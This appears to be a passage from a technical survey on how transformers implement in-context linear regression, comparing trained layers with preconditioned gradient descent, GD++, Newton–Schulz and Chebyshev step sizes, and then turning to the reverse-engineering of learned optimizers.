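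Suppose the inputs have two dimensions with variances $\lambda = (9, 1)$, and each prompt has ten examples. Then $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k = 1$, and

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1.1 \cdot 9 + 1} \approx 0.092 , \qquad a_2 = \frac{1}{1.1 \cdot 1 + 1} \approx 0.476 .$$

The layer's step is about five times as large per unit of gradient in the flat direction as in the steep one. On average, the step multiplies the initial error by $1 - a_i \lambda_i$, which is 0.17 in the steep direction and 0.52 in the flat one. With 100 examples, the best preconditioner would reduce these factors to 0.02 and 0.10.

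That improvement requires training on longer prompts. A layer trained on ten-example prompts keeps the same $a_i$ on a thousand-example prompt. The fluctuations of $A$ then average out, but the prediction still falls short by 17 percent in one direction and 52 percent in the other.

When all variances equal one, the formula reduces to a single step size, $n/(n + d + 1)$. After the step, the squared error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ times that of always predicting zero. In the setting of Garg and colleagues, with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, this ratio is 0.34. Their 12-layer transformer reached 0.0006, which no single linear attention layer can come near, however long it is trained.

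### A preconditioner stored in the weights

Suppose now that the weights stay as they are, but the variances of the inputs change from $(9, 1)$ to $(1, 9)$. The first direction has become flat, and the layer takes a tiny step in it. The second has become steep, and the layer takes a large one. The average error factors become

$$1 - 0.092 \cdot 1 \approx 0.91 , \qquad 1 - 0.476 \cdot 9 \approx -3.3 .$$

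Almost all of the error remains in the first direction, but in the second the step overshoots, and the error changes sign and more than triples in size. The formula for the squared error gives the size of this effect. For comparison, the table includes a plain gradient step with a step size of about 0.093, the best single value for the original variances.

| Average squared error, ten examples | Variances (9, 1), as in training | Variances (1, 9) |
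|---|---|---|
| Always answering zero | 10 | 10 |
| One plain gradient step | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| One step with the learned preconditioner | 2.1 | 133 |

The plain step treats both directions alike, so the swap doesn't affect it. In training, the preconditioner does slightly better than the plain step. The gain is small here because queries rarely extend far in the flat direction, so errors there add little to the loss. After the swap, the preconditioner does 13 times worse than predicting zero.

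The ten examples in the swapped prompt clearly vary more in the second direction, so a solver that computed $A$ from them could shorten its step there. But a single linear attention layer uses the examples only to compute the gradient. Its preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it reflects the curvature of typical training prompts. In deeper networks, an early layer can transform the inputs according to the prompt's own curvature before later layers use them, as GD++ does.

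Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, reached the same conclusion about a single linear layer. They found that the layer's predictions remain accurate under several kinds of change between training and use, but not when the input distribution changes. Plain gradient descent does not solve this problem when variances differ, because after one step from zero, its prediction in a long prompt is close to $x_{\text{query}} \cdot \Sigma w$ rather than $x_{\text{query}} \cdot w$.

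Zhang and colleagues prove that training still reaches a global minimum when the covariance varies across training prompts, but the resulting layer remains brittle under mild shifts. In the two-dimensional example, if half of the training prompts have variances $(9, 1)$ and the other half $(1, 9)$, the best compromise is the plain gradient step in the table, with 0.093 in both directions. That step would still overshoot on a prompt with a variance of 30 in one direction. More varied training changes the matrix, but the layer still applies the same matrix to every prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger nonlinear transformers handled such shifts better, especially after training on varied covariances.

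### Several layers: minima and critical points

Ahn and colleagues prove weaker theorems for deeper networks. Some of their theorems identify a global minimum, meaning weights that give the lowest possible training loss. Others concern only critical points, where the gradient of that loss is zero. A critical point can be a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some directions, instead of a minimum.

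| Network | Inputs | Algorithm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer | Gaussian, any covariance | One preconditioned step | Global minimum |
| One layer with ReLU attention | Gaussian, equal variances | The same weights as for a plain step, with a larger scale | Global minimum, with one row of weights set to zero |
| Two linear layers that leave the inputs unchanged, with symmetric weights | Gaussian, equal variances | Two steps with a step size for each coordinate | Global minimum under these restrictions |
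| Any number of linear layers that leave the inputs unchanged | Gaussian, any covariance | One step per layer, preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Gradient arbitrarily close to zero |
| Any number of linear layers that may also transform the inputs | Gaussian, any covariance | The same, plus a transformation of the inputs (GD++ when the variances are equal) | Gradient arbitrarily close to zero |

ReLU attention replaces negative inner products with zero, which removes about half of the examples from the sum. For long prompts, the best scale is therefore about twice as large as for linear attention.

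The results for any number of layers assume that the true weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead of the identity. This describes a problem that had equal variances in all directions before its inputs were linearly distorted and passed to the network. Undoing the distortion helps equally in every direction, so the best preconditioner no longer needs a regularizer that treats directions differently. Each layer $\ell$ can use $P_\ell = c_\ell \Sigma^{-1}$ with its own number $c_\ell$.

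Ahn and colleagues prove the result for unchanged inputs by symmetry. Once the inputs are rescaled to have equal variance in all directions, rotating them doesn't change the distribution of prompts. So if every layer's preconditioner is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, the gradient of the training loss favors no direction. Changing the preconditioners within this family then reduces the loss as fast as changing them without restriction would. Because the loss can't fall below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small somewhere in the family. The proof doesn't establish whether the loss is low there. The gradient might also approach zero without ever reaching it, and they show that the loss can have several critical points.

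Their experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained three-layer linear transformers on 20 examples in five dimensions, where the smallest variance was a sixteenth of the largest. They started from random matrices and repeated the training with five different covariances. The loss fell almost to zero, and the matrix in each layer approached a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Its distance from a multiple of the identity did not shrink, which rules out plain gradient descent. When the layers could also transform the inputs, the steps grew from the first layer to the last, as expected if each transformation makes the next layer's problem better conditioned.

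However, the best preconditioner does not always have the form that symmetry suggests. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analysed two linear layers with shared weights, on two-dimensional inputs with equal variances. With fewer than 15 examples per prompt, the symmetric solution, a multiple of the identity, is best. With 15 or more, this solution is a saddle point, and the two global minima also rotate the gradient slightly, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Solving Ott's equations for 100 examples gives a preconditioner that multiplies the gradient by about 0.97 and rotates it by about five degrees. For longer prompts, the angle shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

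A rotation can help even when all directions are alike, because it partly replaces the different step sizes that shared weights rule out. Two different step sizes multiply an error by $(1 - \eta_1 c)(1 - \eta_2 c)$ when the curvature is $c$. This product can dip slightly below zero in the middle of the range of curvatures, which keeps it closer to zero at the ends. Shared weights make the two steps equal, so the product becomes a square, which is never negative. Repeating the same rotation can get around this limit in part, since two quarter turns amount to a change of sign. This also suggests why the effect needs at least two layers. For one layer, Ott recovers the formula of Ahn and colleagues, without any rotation.

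Ott also found the rotation numerically in larger networks. With six shared layers in five dimensions, it appeared at ten examples. A small rotating part in a trained network's matrix therefore does not necessarily mean that training was incomplete.

### Whether training reaches these solutions

A network could have an excellent global minimum that gradient descent never finds. The convergence proofs mostly assume gradient flow, an idealization in which the base optimizer takes infinitely small steps on the average loss over all possible prompts, so they leave out the noise of training on small batches.

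Even for one linear layer the training loss is not convex, because the output depends on a product of weights. In the simplest case, a number $a$ scales the comparison of keys with queries and a number $b$ scales the values, and the effective step size is $ab$. With positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that depend on the data, the loss is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(c_2 - c_1\, ab)^2}{2 c_1} .$$

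All pairs with $ab = c_2/c_1$ are equally good. The point $a = b = 0$ has zero gradient but isn't a minimum, so training that starts exactly there never moves. If $a$ and $b$ both start positive, gradient flow reaches the best value of $ab$, because the squared gradient is $2c_1(a^2 + b^2)$ times the remaining loss and so can't vanish before then.

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the full matrices of a single linear attention layer reaches a global minimum on regression prompts if it starts from a suitable random point. This holds whether or not the variances are equal. Ahn and colleagues note that this minimum has the same structure as the one they found independently. For one linear layer and Gaussian regression prompts, training therefore reaches the best solution, which is the preconditioned step.

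Sequences in which each element depends on the previous one are harder to analyse. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies one linear layer that learns to predict $s_{t+1} = W s_t$. $W$ is diagonal and multiplies each coordinate by a random complex number of length one. Each token already contains the current and the previous element. At the start of training, all relevant weights are zero except for two blocks, which are multiples of the identity.

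They prove that training produces one step of plain gradient descent if the first element of the sequence meets a condition on its moments. Some fourth and sixth moments must be finite, and any product of powers of up to four different coordinates must average to zero if one coordinate appears exactly once. Independent coordinates with mean zero, such as normally distributed ones, satisfy this condition. The off-diagonal weights then have zero gradient throughout training, so only $a$ and $b$ change. The trained layer takes one gradient step, starting from zero, on the inner loss over neighbouring pairs.

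But this optimizer can be a poor one. With a normally distributed first element, its prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, even after training on very long sequences. The cause is again a fixed step size. Since $W$ changes only the phase of a coordinate, a coordinate that starts at $z$ has a squared length of $z^2$ forever, and this is also its curvature. In a long sequence, one step of size $\eta$ predicts $\eta z^2$ times the correct value. The average squared error is

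$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, z^2 (1 - \eta z^2)^2 \right], \qquad \text{smallest at} \quad \eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{\mathbb{E}[z^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2} .$$

Since $z^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the prediction is on average a fifth of the true value. Rare large values of $z$ dominate the loss and keep the step small on all sequences.

A longer context can't fix this, because the curvature within a sequence never changes. In regression, a longer prompt does help, because its curvature approaches the covariance of the training distribution, which is the same for every prompt. Zheng and colleagues prove that their one-step optimizer predicts correctly only under a much stricter condition, which normal distributions don't meet. One distribution that meets it puts a single nonzero entry of fixed size in a random coordinate. The curvature is then the same in every sequence,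 so one step size is right for all of them. Zheng and colleagues expect deeper networks to do better, and the multi-layer experiments of von Oswald and colleagues suggest the same.

Their other negative result concerns the moment condition, which fails if every sequence starts with a vector of ones. They prove that training then does not end at plain gradient descent, because the off-diagonal weights have nonzero gradients at the point that would implement it. When they block these gradients, training again produces the plain step. The proof covers only this starting vector, but it shows that next-element training doesn't always produce plain gradient descent.

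It seems to produce something similar instead. In simulations with five coordinates and sequences of 100 elements, the two important blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which resembles a preconditioned step. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the normally distributed case with random initial weights, the blocks were again diagonal, but each coordinate had its own step size, and the predictions were no better than before.

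For several layers, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, obtained results by making all layers share their weights. Such a looped transformer applies one layer $L$ times, so a single matrix has to serve as the preconditioner for every step. They fix most of the other weights in advance. Within this restricted family, they prove that the global minimum takes $L$ preconditioned gradient steps, with a preconditioner close to $\Sigma^{-1}$. This is a stronger statement than the one about critical points, but it needs extremely long prompts. The theorem requires

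$$\frac{8 L d^2}{\sqrt{n}} \le \frac{1}{2^{2L}} ,$$

which for two loops in two dimensions means more than a million examples. Ott's rotation is compatible with it. The proof of Gatmiry and colleagues takes square roots of the preconditioner, as one can with a symmetric positive matrix, while Ott searched all matrices. At a million examples the rotation would be less than a tenth of a degree.

Their convergence theorem is narrower still, since it assumes equal variances and also fixes the one remaining vector of weights at its best value, zero. Gradient flow then brings the loss below a small threshold that shrinks as prompts get longer. The proof shows that, above a certain level of loss, the squared gradient is at least

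$$\tfrac{1}{16}\, \text{loss}^{(2L-1)/L} .$$

A high loss therefore always comes with a sizeable gradient, and training can't get stuck at a bad critical point. In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, the preconditioner came very close to the identity with far fewer examples than the theorem requires, even with fewer examples than dimensions. One looped layer also reached about the same loss as an ordinary network with a separate layer for each loop. But they had no proof for separate layers, and listed that case and nonlinear attention as open questions.

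They also bound the error of a trained looped transformer on inputs with a new covariance, provided the new variance is less than twice the training variance in every direction. This is the usual stability limit for a step of size one, because preconditioning by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the curvature in each direction equal to the ratio of the new variance to the old. The swap from $(9, 1)$ to $(1, 9)$ raises this ratio to nine in the second direction. Each pass through the layer then multiplies the error there by about $-8$, and three passes by about $-512$.

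## What the convergence rate across layers reveals

Most of the theory of deep linear transformers treats each layer as one gradient step. If a trained network works this way, numerical analysis gives a limit on how fast its error can fall from layer to layer. The error of trained networks falls much faster than plain gradient descent allows. This rules out some algorithms, but fewer than it first seemed to, because networks whose layers resemble gradient steps can also converge very fast.

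### Three rates

To shrink its initial error by a factor $\varepsilon$, plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For accelerated methods, the number is proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa} \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The best-known accelerated method is momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one.

Newton–Schulz iteration is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature as well as the gradient. It improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $A$, and $Mb$ then gives the weights:

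$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k A M_k .$$

The residual $E_k = I - M_k A$ is zero when $M_k$ is the exact inverse. Substituting the rule into this definition gives

$$E_{k+1} = E_k^2 ,$$

so each step squares the residual.

If $M_0$ is the best gradient step size times the identity, Newton–Schulz starts from the residual that one gradient step leaves, which is 0.98 in the slowest directions for $\kappa = 100$. Each step squares this residual, giving 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.73, 0.53, 0.28, 0.08, 0.006, 0.00004 and about $10^{-9}$. Most of the steps are needed to bring the residual well below one, and their number grows like $\log \kappa$. After that, the number of correct digits doubles with every step, so high precision takes only about $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ more steps.

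| Method | Steps, up to constant factors | $\kappa = 100$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | $\kappa = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | about 690 | about 69,000 |
| Accelerated methods | $\sqrt{\kappa}\, \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | about 70 | about 690 |
| Newton–Schulz | $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 10 | 17 |

With this starting point, $k$ Newton–Schulz steps give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps from zero, because both leave the residual $(I - \eta A)^{2^k}$. The two methods pass through the same solutions at different speeds, so telling them apart requires measuring how a network's predictions change from layer to layer, not just its predictions at one layer.

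### Progress from layer to layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues measured this progress in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), using the 12-layer GPT-2-style network of Garg and colleagues and the same 20-dimensional prompts. Training teaches only the last layer to output an answer, so they froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer. The predictions improved with depth.

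They then compared each layer with known solvers in two ways. The first compares errors by taking the cosine between the network's prediction errors at all positions of a prompt and the solver's. The second compares induced weights. It keeps a prompt's examples fixed, gives the network many random queries, fits a linear model to the answers, and takes the cosine between the fitted weights and the solver's. For each layer, they looked for the number of solver steps that gave the highest similarity.

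By the first measure, the best-matching number of Newton–Schulz iterations rose by about three per layer, from 2 at layer 3 to 5 at layer 4, 8 at layer 5, 14 at layer 7 and 20 at layer 9. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, from fewer than a hundred at layer 6 to about 200 at layer 7 and several hundred at layer 8, so some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The network also converged faster than conjugate gradient, an accelerated method that chooses its steps separately for each problem.

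The evidence is in these trends, not in the similarities themselves. All of these solvers eventually reach the least-squares answer, so they all resemble the last layers. In those layers, the highest similarity of errors was 0.994 for Newton–Schulz and 0.987 for gradient descent. The similarity of induced weights was slightly higher for gradient descent, at 0.978, than for Newton–Schulz, at 0.974.

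The figure of three iterations per layer also depends on the choice of $M_0$. Fu and colleagues set it to a multiple of $A$ instead of the identity. In a direction with curvature $c$, the remaining error is then $(1 - \alpha c^2)^{2^k}$ for some constant $\alpha$, and squaring $c$ slows convergence in flat directions. For $\kappa = 100$, this start needs 17 iterations instead of 10. In flat directions, three iterations are then equivalent to multiplying the number of gradient descent steps by about $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. Starting from the identity, the same progress would take only one and a half iterations per layer.

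In a harder test, the inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and every prompt had its own random orientation, so a preconditioner stored in the weights couldn't help. The last layers still matched about 21 Newton–Schulz iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The number of iterations may have stayed the same partly because the original prompts also become badly conditioned at around 20 examples. The similarity of induced weights, however, fell to at most 0.935, possibly because a weight error in a flat direction adds one hundredth as much to the training loss as the same error in a steep one.

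Fu and colleagues found the same fast convergence when the transformer had 24 layers, when it had one attention head per layer, and when the labels were slightly noisy. They did not find it in a 10-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one element at a time, where a readout from the first layer was as accurate as the whole network. The LSTM's errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which takes one step for each new example, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM has to learn this way because its memory is limited, whereas attention gives a transformer access to all the examples at every layer.

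They also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton–Schulz iterations. In their construction, each token stores $M x_i$ next to $x_i$. Attention sums products of these vectors to give $M A M x_i$, up to a constant factor, so each iteration needs only one layer. They conclude that the trained network approximates some second-order method, but don't claim that it runs Newton–Schulz in particular. BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from successive gradients, also advanced in proportion to the layers.

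### Fast convergence from gradient-like layers

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, offer an explanation that stays closer to gradient descent. They prove that GD++ also needs only about $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers. A GD++ layer takes a gradient step on the labels and also changes the inputs:

$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma A)\, x_i .$$

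Linear attention can do this if the inputs serve as keys, queries and values, because the average of $x_j (x_j \cdot x_i)$ over the examples is $A x_i$. The new inputs have the curvature matrix $(I - \gamma A) A (I - \gamma A)$, so each curvature $c$ becomes

$$c\,(1 - \gamma c)^2 .$$

In the proof, $\gamma = 1/(3 c_{\max})$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest curvature at the current layer. Each layer then multiplies the curvature of the steepest direction by $4/9$ and hardly changes that of very flat directions, so a large condition number $\kappa$ falls by a factor of about 2.25 per layer. Once $\kappa = 1 + \delta$ with $\delta$ small, the next layer reduces it to about $1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\delta^2$, so convergence becomes quadratic, as in Newton–Schulz.

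Starting from $\kappa = 100$, the condition number falls to 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07, 1.003 and 1.000009 over the first nine layers, and is effectively one after the tenth. One ordinary gradient step then solves the problem to well within $10^{-6}$. The total is eleven layers, compared with ten Newton–Schulz steps and 690 gradient steps. However, the network stores $\gamma$ in its weights, so the calculation assumes that the largest curvature is about the same in every prompt.

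Training found similarly fast solutions. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained separate GD++ networks with one to seven layers on 20 noiseless examples in ten dimensions. The loss was 1.8 with one layer, and 0.34, 0.019, 0.0001 and $10^{-7}$ with two, three, four and five layers. Each of these added layers reduced the loss by a larger factor than the one before, with factors of 5, 18, 190 and 870. Plain gradient descent would eventually reduce the loss by a roughly constant factor per step. The sixth and seventh layers still helped, but less. When the label noise varied between prompts, networks with fewer restrictions learned a more elaborate rule with a momentum-like term.

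The difference in speed comes from polynomial degree. Each solver multiplies the error in a direction with curvature $c$ by a polynomial $r(c)$, which equals one at $c = 0$ because the examples contain no information about a direction without curvature. To solve the problem, the polynomial has to drop to nearly zero by $c_{\min}$ and stay there up to $c_{\max}$. A low-degree polynomial can't do both when $c_{\min}$ is small relative to $c_{\max}$.

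Each gradient step multiplies a polynomial in $c$ by one factor $1 - \eta c$, so $t$ steps give degree $t$. Momentum also raises the degree by only one per step. Newton–Schulz doubles the degree at each step, reaching $2^k$ after $k$ steps from the identity. GD++ can triple it, because each layer applies a cubic of the form $c(1 - \gamma c)^2$ to the previous layer's result. High degree is necessary for fast convergence but not sufficient. Ten Newton–Schulz steps produce a polynomial of degree 1,024, although one of degree about 70 could achieve the same result.

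In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a similar count to interpret trained linear transformers. One linear attention layer can form powers of a matrix up to the third, and two layers can form powers up to the ninth. Newton–Schulz, started from a multiple of the matrix, reaches the third power after one step and the seventh after two. A third-order variant, which cubes the residual at each step, reaches the fifth and the seventeenth. On prompts with 50 examples in ten dimensions, the trained networks' outputs lay between those of the two methods, as the count suggests.

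GD++ could also produce the trend in Fu and colleagues' experiments. In flat directions, a layer with $\gamma = 1/(3c_{\max})$ multiplies the equivalent number of gradient steps by 2.25, close to the 2.8 for three of their Newton–Schulz iterations. Their measurements therefore fit both GD++ and Newton–Schulz, but they don't show that the network runs GD++, because it has softmax attention and feedforward layers.

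Fu and colleagues had argued that gradient methods can't reach such rates, citing classical lower bounds. These bounds apply to methods that get information about the problem from one new gradient at a time. A GD++ layer transforms all the inputs in parallel, so the next gradient belongs to a different, better conditioned problem, and the bounds don't apply. Whether GD++ is first-order or second-order is then mostly a question of naming. Both groups call it second-order, and Fu and colleagues cite the result as support for their claim.

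### Why learned step sizes differ between layers

Even if every layer takes a plain gradient step, training should not make all the steps equally long. With a fixed number of steps $T$, the error in each direction depends on the product of the factors $1 - \eta_t c$. The step sizes that minimize the largest value of this product between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the Chebyshev steps:

$$\eta_t = \left[ \frac{c_{\max} + c_{\min}}{2} + \frac{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}{2} \cos\!\left( \frac{2t+1}{2T}\,\pi \right) \right]^{-1}, \qquad t = 0, \ldots, T-1 .$$

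For two steps and curvatures between 1 and 9, the formula gives step sizes of about 0.13 and 0.46. Together they reduce the error to at most 0.47 of its initial size, whereas two steps with the best equal size, 0.2, only guarantee 0.64. The longer step exceeds the stability limit of $2/9$ and by itself would multiply the error in the steepest direction by $-3.1$. The shorter step multiplies that error by $-0.15$, so the two steps together still reduce it. As $T$ grows, the average reduction per step approaches that of the best accelerated methods, without any momentum.

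In deep unfolding, a signal processing technique, engineers write out a fixed number of gradient steps as the layers of a network and train the step sizes. The learned sizes often zigzag from layer to layer. Takabe and Wadayama (2020) used the Chebyshev steps to explain this pattern in *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent*. They trained such networks on a 300-dimensional problem with curvatures between about 1 and 9. In five training runs with different matrices, the learned sizes agreed with one another and, once sorted, lay close to the Chebyshev steps. The zigzag order depended on the training procedure and the initial values, and it does not affect the final result.

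The learned steps did not match the Chebyshev steps exactly. After six steps, the largest fraction of the error remaining in any direction was 0.262 for equal steps, 0.074 for the learned steps and 0.029 for the Chebyshev steps. Training minimizes the average error, so it reduces error more in ranges that contain many curvatures, even if that makes the worst case larger. *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step* (2020), a longer follow-up, extends the idea to other iterative methods, including the Jacobi method for linear systems.

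Transformers that take gradient steps face the same choice, so different step sizes in different layers don't imply an unfamiliar algorithm. A temporary rise in error at some layer also doesn't mean that the network has stopped optimizing. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for linear transformers that leave their inputs unchanged. If the average error falls at every layer for every possible input covariance, all the layers must apply the same preconditioner. In a network with unequal steps, the average error therefore rises at some layer for some covariance.

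### How many layers a problem requires

Gatmiry and colleagues also prove how much depth is necessary. They consider networks that must solve every noiseless regression problem whose curvatures lie in a given range, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature in the range to the smallest. A network whose layers leave the inputs unchanged needs at least about $\sqrt{\kappa}$ layers. With fewer, its error on some problem is at least half as large as the correct answer. The minimum falls to the order of $\log \kappa$ if the layers may change the inputs. Both bounds hold for linear and ReLU attention, and both are essentially the best possible, since Chebyshev steps match the first and the Newton–Schulz construction of Fu and colleagues matches the second.

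The proof multiplies all the example inputs and labels by a common factor. This changes the network's answer but not the correct weights. With linear attention, the answer is a polynomial in the factor. It equals zero when the factor is zero, because all-zero examples contain no information. The polynomial must also stay close to the correct value over a wide range of factors, which requires a high degree.

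Here $\kappa$ covers all the problems together, so even perfectly conditioned prompts can require depth. In one experiment, the inputs within each prompt varied equally in all directions, but the variance differed between prompts, so again one stored step size couldn't suit them all. The variance ranged from 1 to a maximum of 2, 4 or 8, and the wider the range, the more layers the networks needed for a low loss.

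These limits also help to interpret the original results of Garg and colleagues. For Gaussian inputs in many dimensions, the eigenvalues of $A$ follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. From it one can calculate the lowest average squared error that $L$ gradient steps can reach when their sizes don't depend on the prompt. With $\rho$ examples per dimension, and a scale on which always answering zero scores one, this is

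$$\frac{1}{1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots + \rho^L} .$$

For $L = 1$, the formula agrees with the best single linear attention layer, apart from small terms that vanish in high dimensions.

With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, twelve well-chosen gradient steps could reach an error of about 0.0001. The 12-layer transformer's error was 0.0006, which doesn't rule out one gradient step per layer. With 20 examples, the best twelve steps leave an error of about $1/13$, or 0.08, but the transformer's error was 0.02. Although the estimate is approximate in 20 dimensions, twelve such steps are very unlikely to explain that result. Momentum with fixed coefficients wouldn't help, because it gives a polynomial of the same degree. The network must either raise the degree faster or adapt its steps to the prompt, as conjugate gradient does. Without rounding errors, conjugate gradient reaches the exact solution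 in at most 20 steps in 20 dimensions.

A convergence rate can rule out whole families of algorithms, given an assumption about how much one layer can compute, but it can't distinguish between GD++, Newton–Schulz and BFGS, which are all fast enough. It also doesn't determine the inner objective. When Fu and colleagues added label noise, they compared the network with Newton–Schulz applied to $A + \lambda I$, which solves ridge regression, and the iteration still converged at the same kind of rate.

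A rate is also informative only if the problem requires several steps. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses deep linear transformers in a limit of large dimension, width and context. When all prompts have the same covariance, depth helps only if the context is limited, because with unlimited examples a single preconditioned step is enough. When the covariance rotates randomly from prompt to prompt, depth brings large improvements even with unlimited context. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives how the advantage of depth also depends on the structure of the distribution of the true weights.

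For sequences from linear dynamical systems, *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* proves that logarithmic depth is enough for the error to fall quickly as the sequence gets longer. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of a single linear layer, which fits the failure Zheng and colleagues found on their rotating sequences. Whether a larger but constant number of layers would suffice is an open question.

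### Newton's method for logistic regression

Least squares is a convenient case for second-order methods because its curvature is the same at all weights, so one matrix inversion is enough. In logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights change. If $p_i$ is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong label of example $i$, the curvature matrix is

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i (1 - p_i)\, x_i x_i^{\mathsf T} + \mu I ,$$

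where $\mu$ is the strength of a ridge penalty. Newton's method multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the current $H$. A network that uses it therefore has to solve a new inversion problem at every step, for instance by running Newton–Schulz as an inner loop.

Giannou and colleagues construct a transformer with linear attention and ReLU feedforward layers that approximates Newton's method. Each Newton step takes $11 + 2k$ layers, where $k$ is the number of inner iterations and grows only logarithmically with the condition number. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the number of Newton steps grows like $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the width grows like $1/\varepsilon^8$ because the feedforward layers have to approximate the probabilities and the step size. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy therefore multiplies the guaranteed width by a hundred million. The construction shows that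 such a network can exist, but it hardly describes what a small trained transformer does.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. On prompts with 26 examples in five dimensions, they counted 13 layers as one Newton step, in line with the construction. Shallow trained transformers still reached a lower logistic loss than Newton's method did with the corresponding number of steps, so they must have used a procedure that needs fewer layers, which the experiments don't identify. The transformers were also trained to output the solution that Newton's method computes, rather than the label of a new query. The result therefore doesn't show whether a transformer trained only to predict labels would learn a second-order method for classification.

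## How to read the update rule from weights and activations

Convergence rates can't distinguish between several fast algorithms, so identifying the one a network uses requires examining its weights and activations. Some of the methods come from research on learned optimizers, which are small neural networks trained to optimize other models. A learned optimizer receives gradients and returns parameter changes, so it is known to be an optimizer, and only the rule it follows has to be identified.

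### Learned optimizers as dynamical systems

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, used recurrent networks as optimizers. The same network handles each parameter $x$ of the target model separately. At step $k$ it takes in the gradient $g_k$ for that parameter, updates an internal state $h$, and reads the parameter change from the state with fixed weights $r$:

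$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + r \cdot h_{k+1} .$$

Momentum has the same form, with a single number as its state and $F(h, g) = \beta h + g$. In a learned optimizer, the state has many dimensions, and the formula for $F$ gives little idea of what $F$ does.

They trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function with a curved valley
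- a small network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points
- a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters that classifies handwritten digits

Training minimized the average loss over a whole optimization run. By this measure, each learned optimizer beat momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though each of the three used the best of 2,500 randomly chosen settings.

The analysis starts with states at rest. A fixed point $h^*$ satisfies $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$, so the state stays there as long as the gradient is zero. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found such points by numerically minimizing the distance between $F(h, 0)$ and $h$. Close to a fixed point, $F$ is nearly linear:

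$$F(h, g) \approx h^* + J\,(h - h^*) + a\, g .$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and $a$ contains the derivatives with respect to the gradient. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of $J$, the equation splits into independent parts,

$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j\, g + \text{constant} ,$$

and each part is a momentum rule. The size of the eigenvalue $\beta_j$ determines how long the optimizer remembers a gradient. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, for example, a gradient's influence halves about every seven steps. The number $\alpha_j$ is the corresponding learning rate.

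This description is useful only if the optimizer operates near a fixed point. On the first three tasks, the states converged to a single fixed point, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for most of the behaviour. On the digits, the states settled at different points along a line, and several eigenvectors acted like momentum with different timescales.

The best evidence comes from an optimizer for linear regression that performed as well as momentum. One eigenvalue stood apart from the rest, and its timescale and learning rate matched the best possible momentum settings for that task. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran only the dynamics associated with this eigenvalue, they behaved almost exactly like the full network. The optimizer began to outperform momentum with further training, so the momentum description fits only one stage of its training.

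Other mechanisms showed up in update functions, which plot the parameter change against the gradient with the optimizer's state held fixed. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, gradient clipping flattens it at the ends, and adaptive methods such as RMSProp change its slope.

The learned optimizers did all of these things. Their update functions flattened for large gradients, although the linear regression problems rarely produced gradients large enough for this to matter. On the digits, the update function even bent back, for unclear reasons. The optimizers for regression and for the digits had a learning-rate schedule. When they received only zero gradients, their states still drifted towards a fixed point, but in directions that $r$ is insensitive to, so the parameters didn't move. As the states drifted,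 the slope of the update function first rose and then fell.

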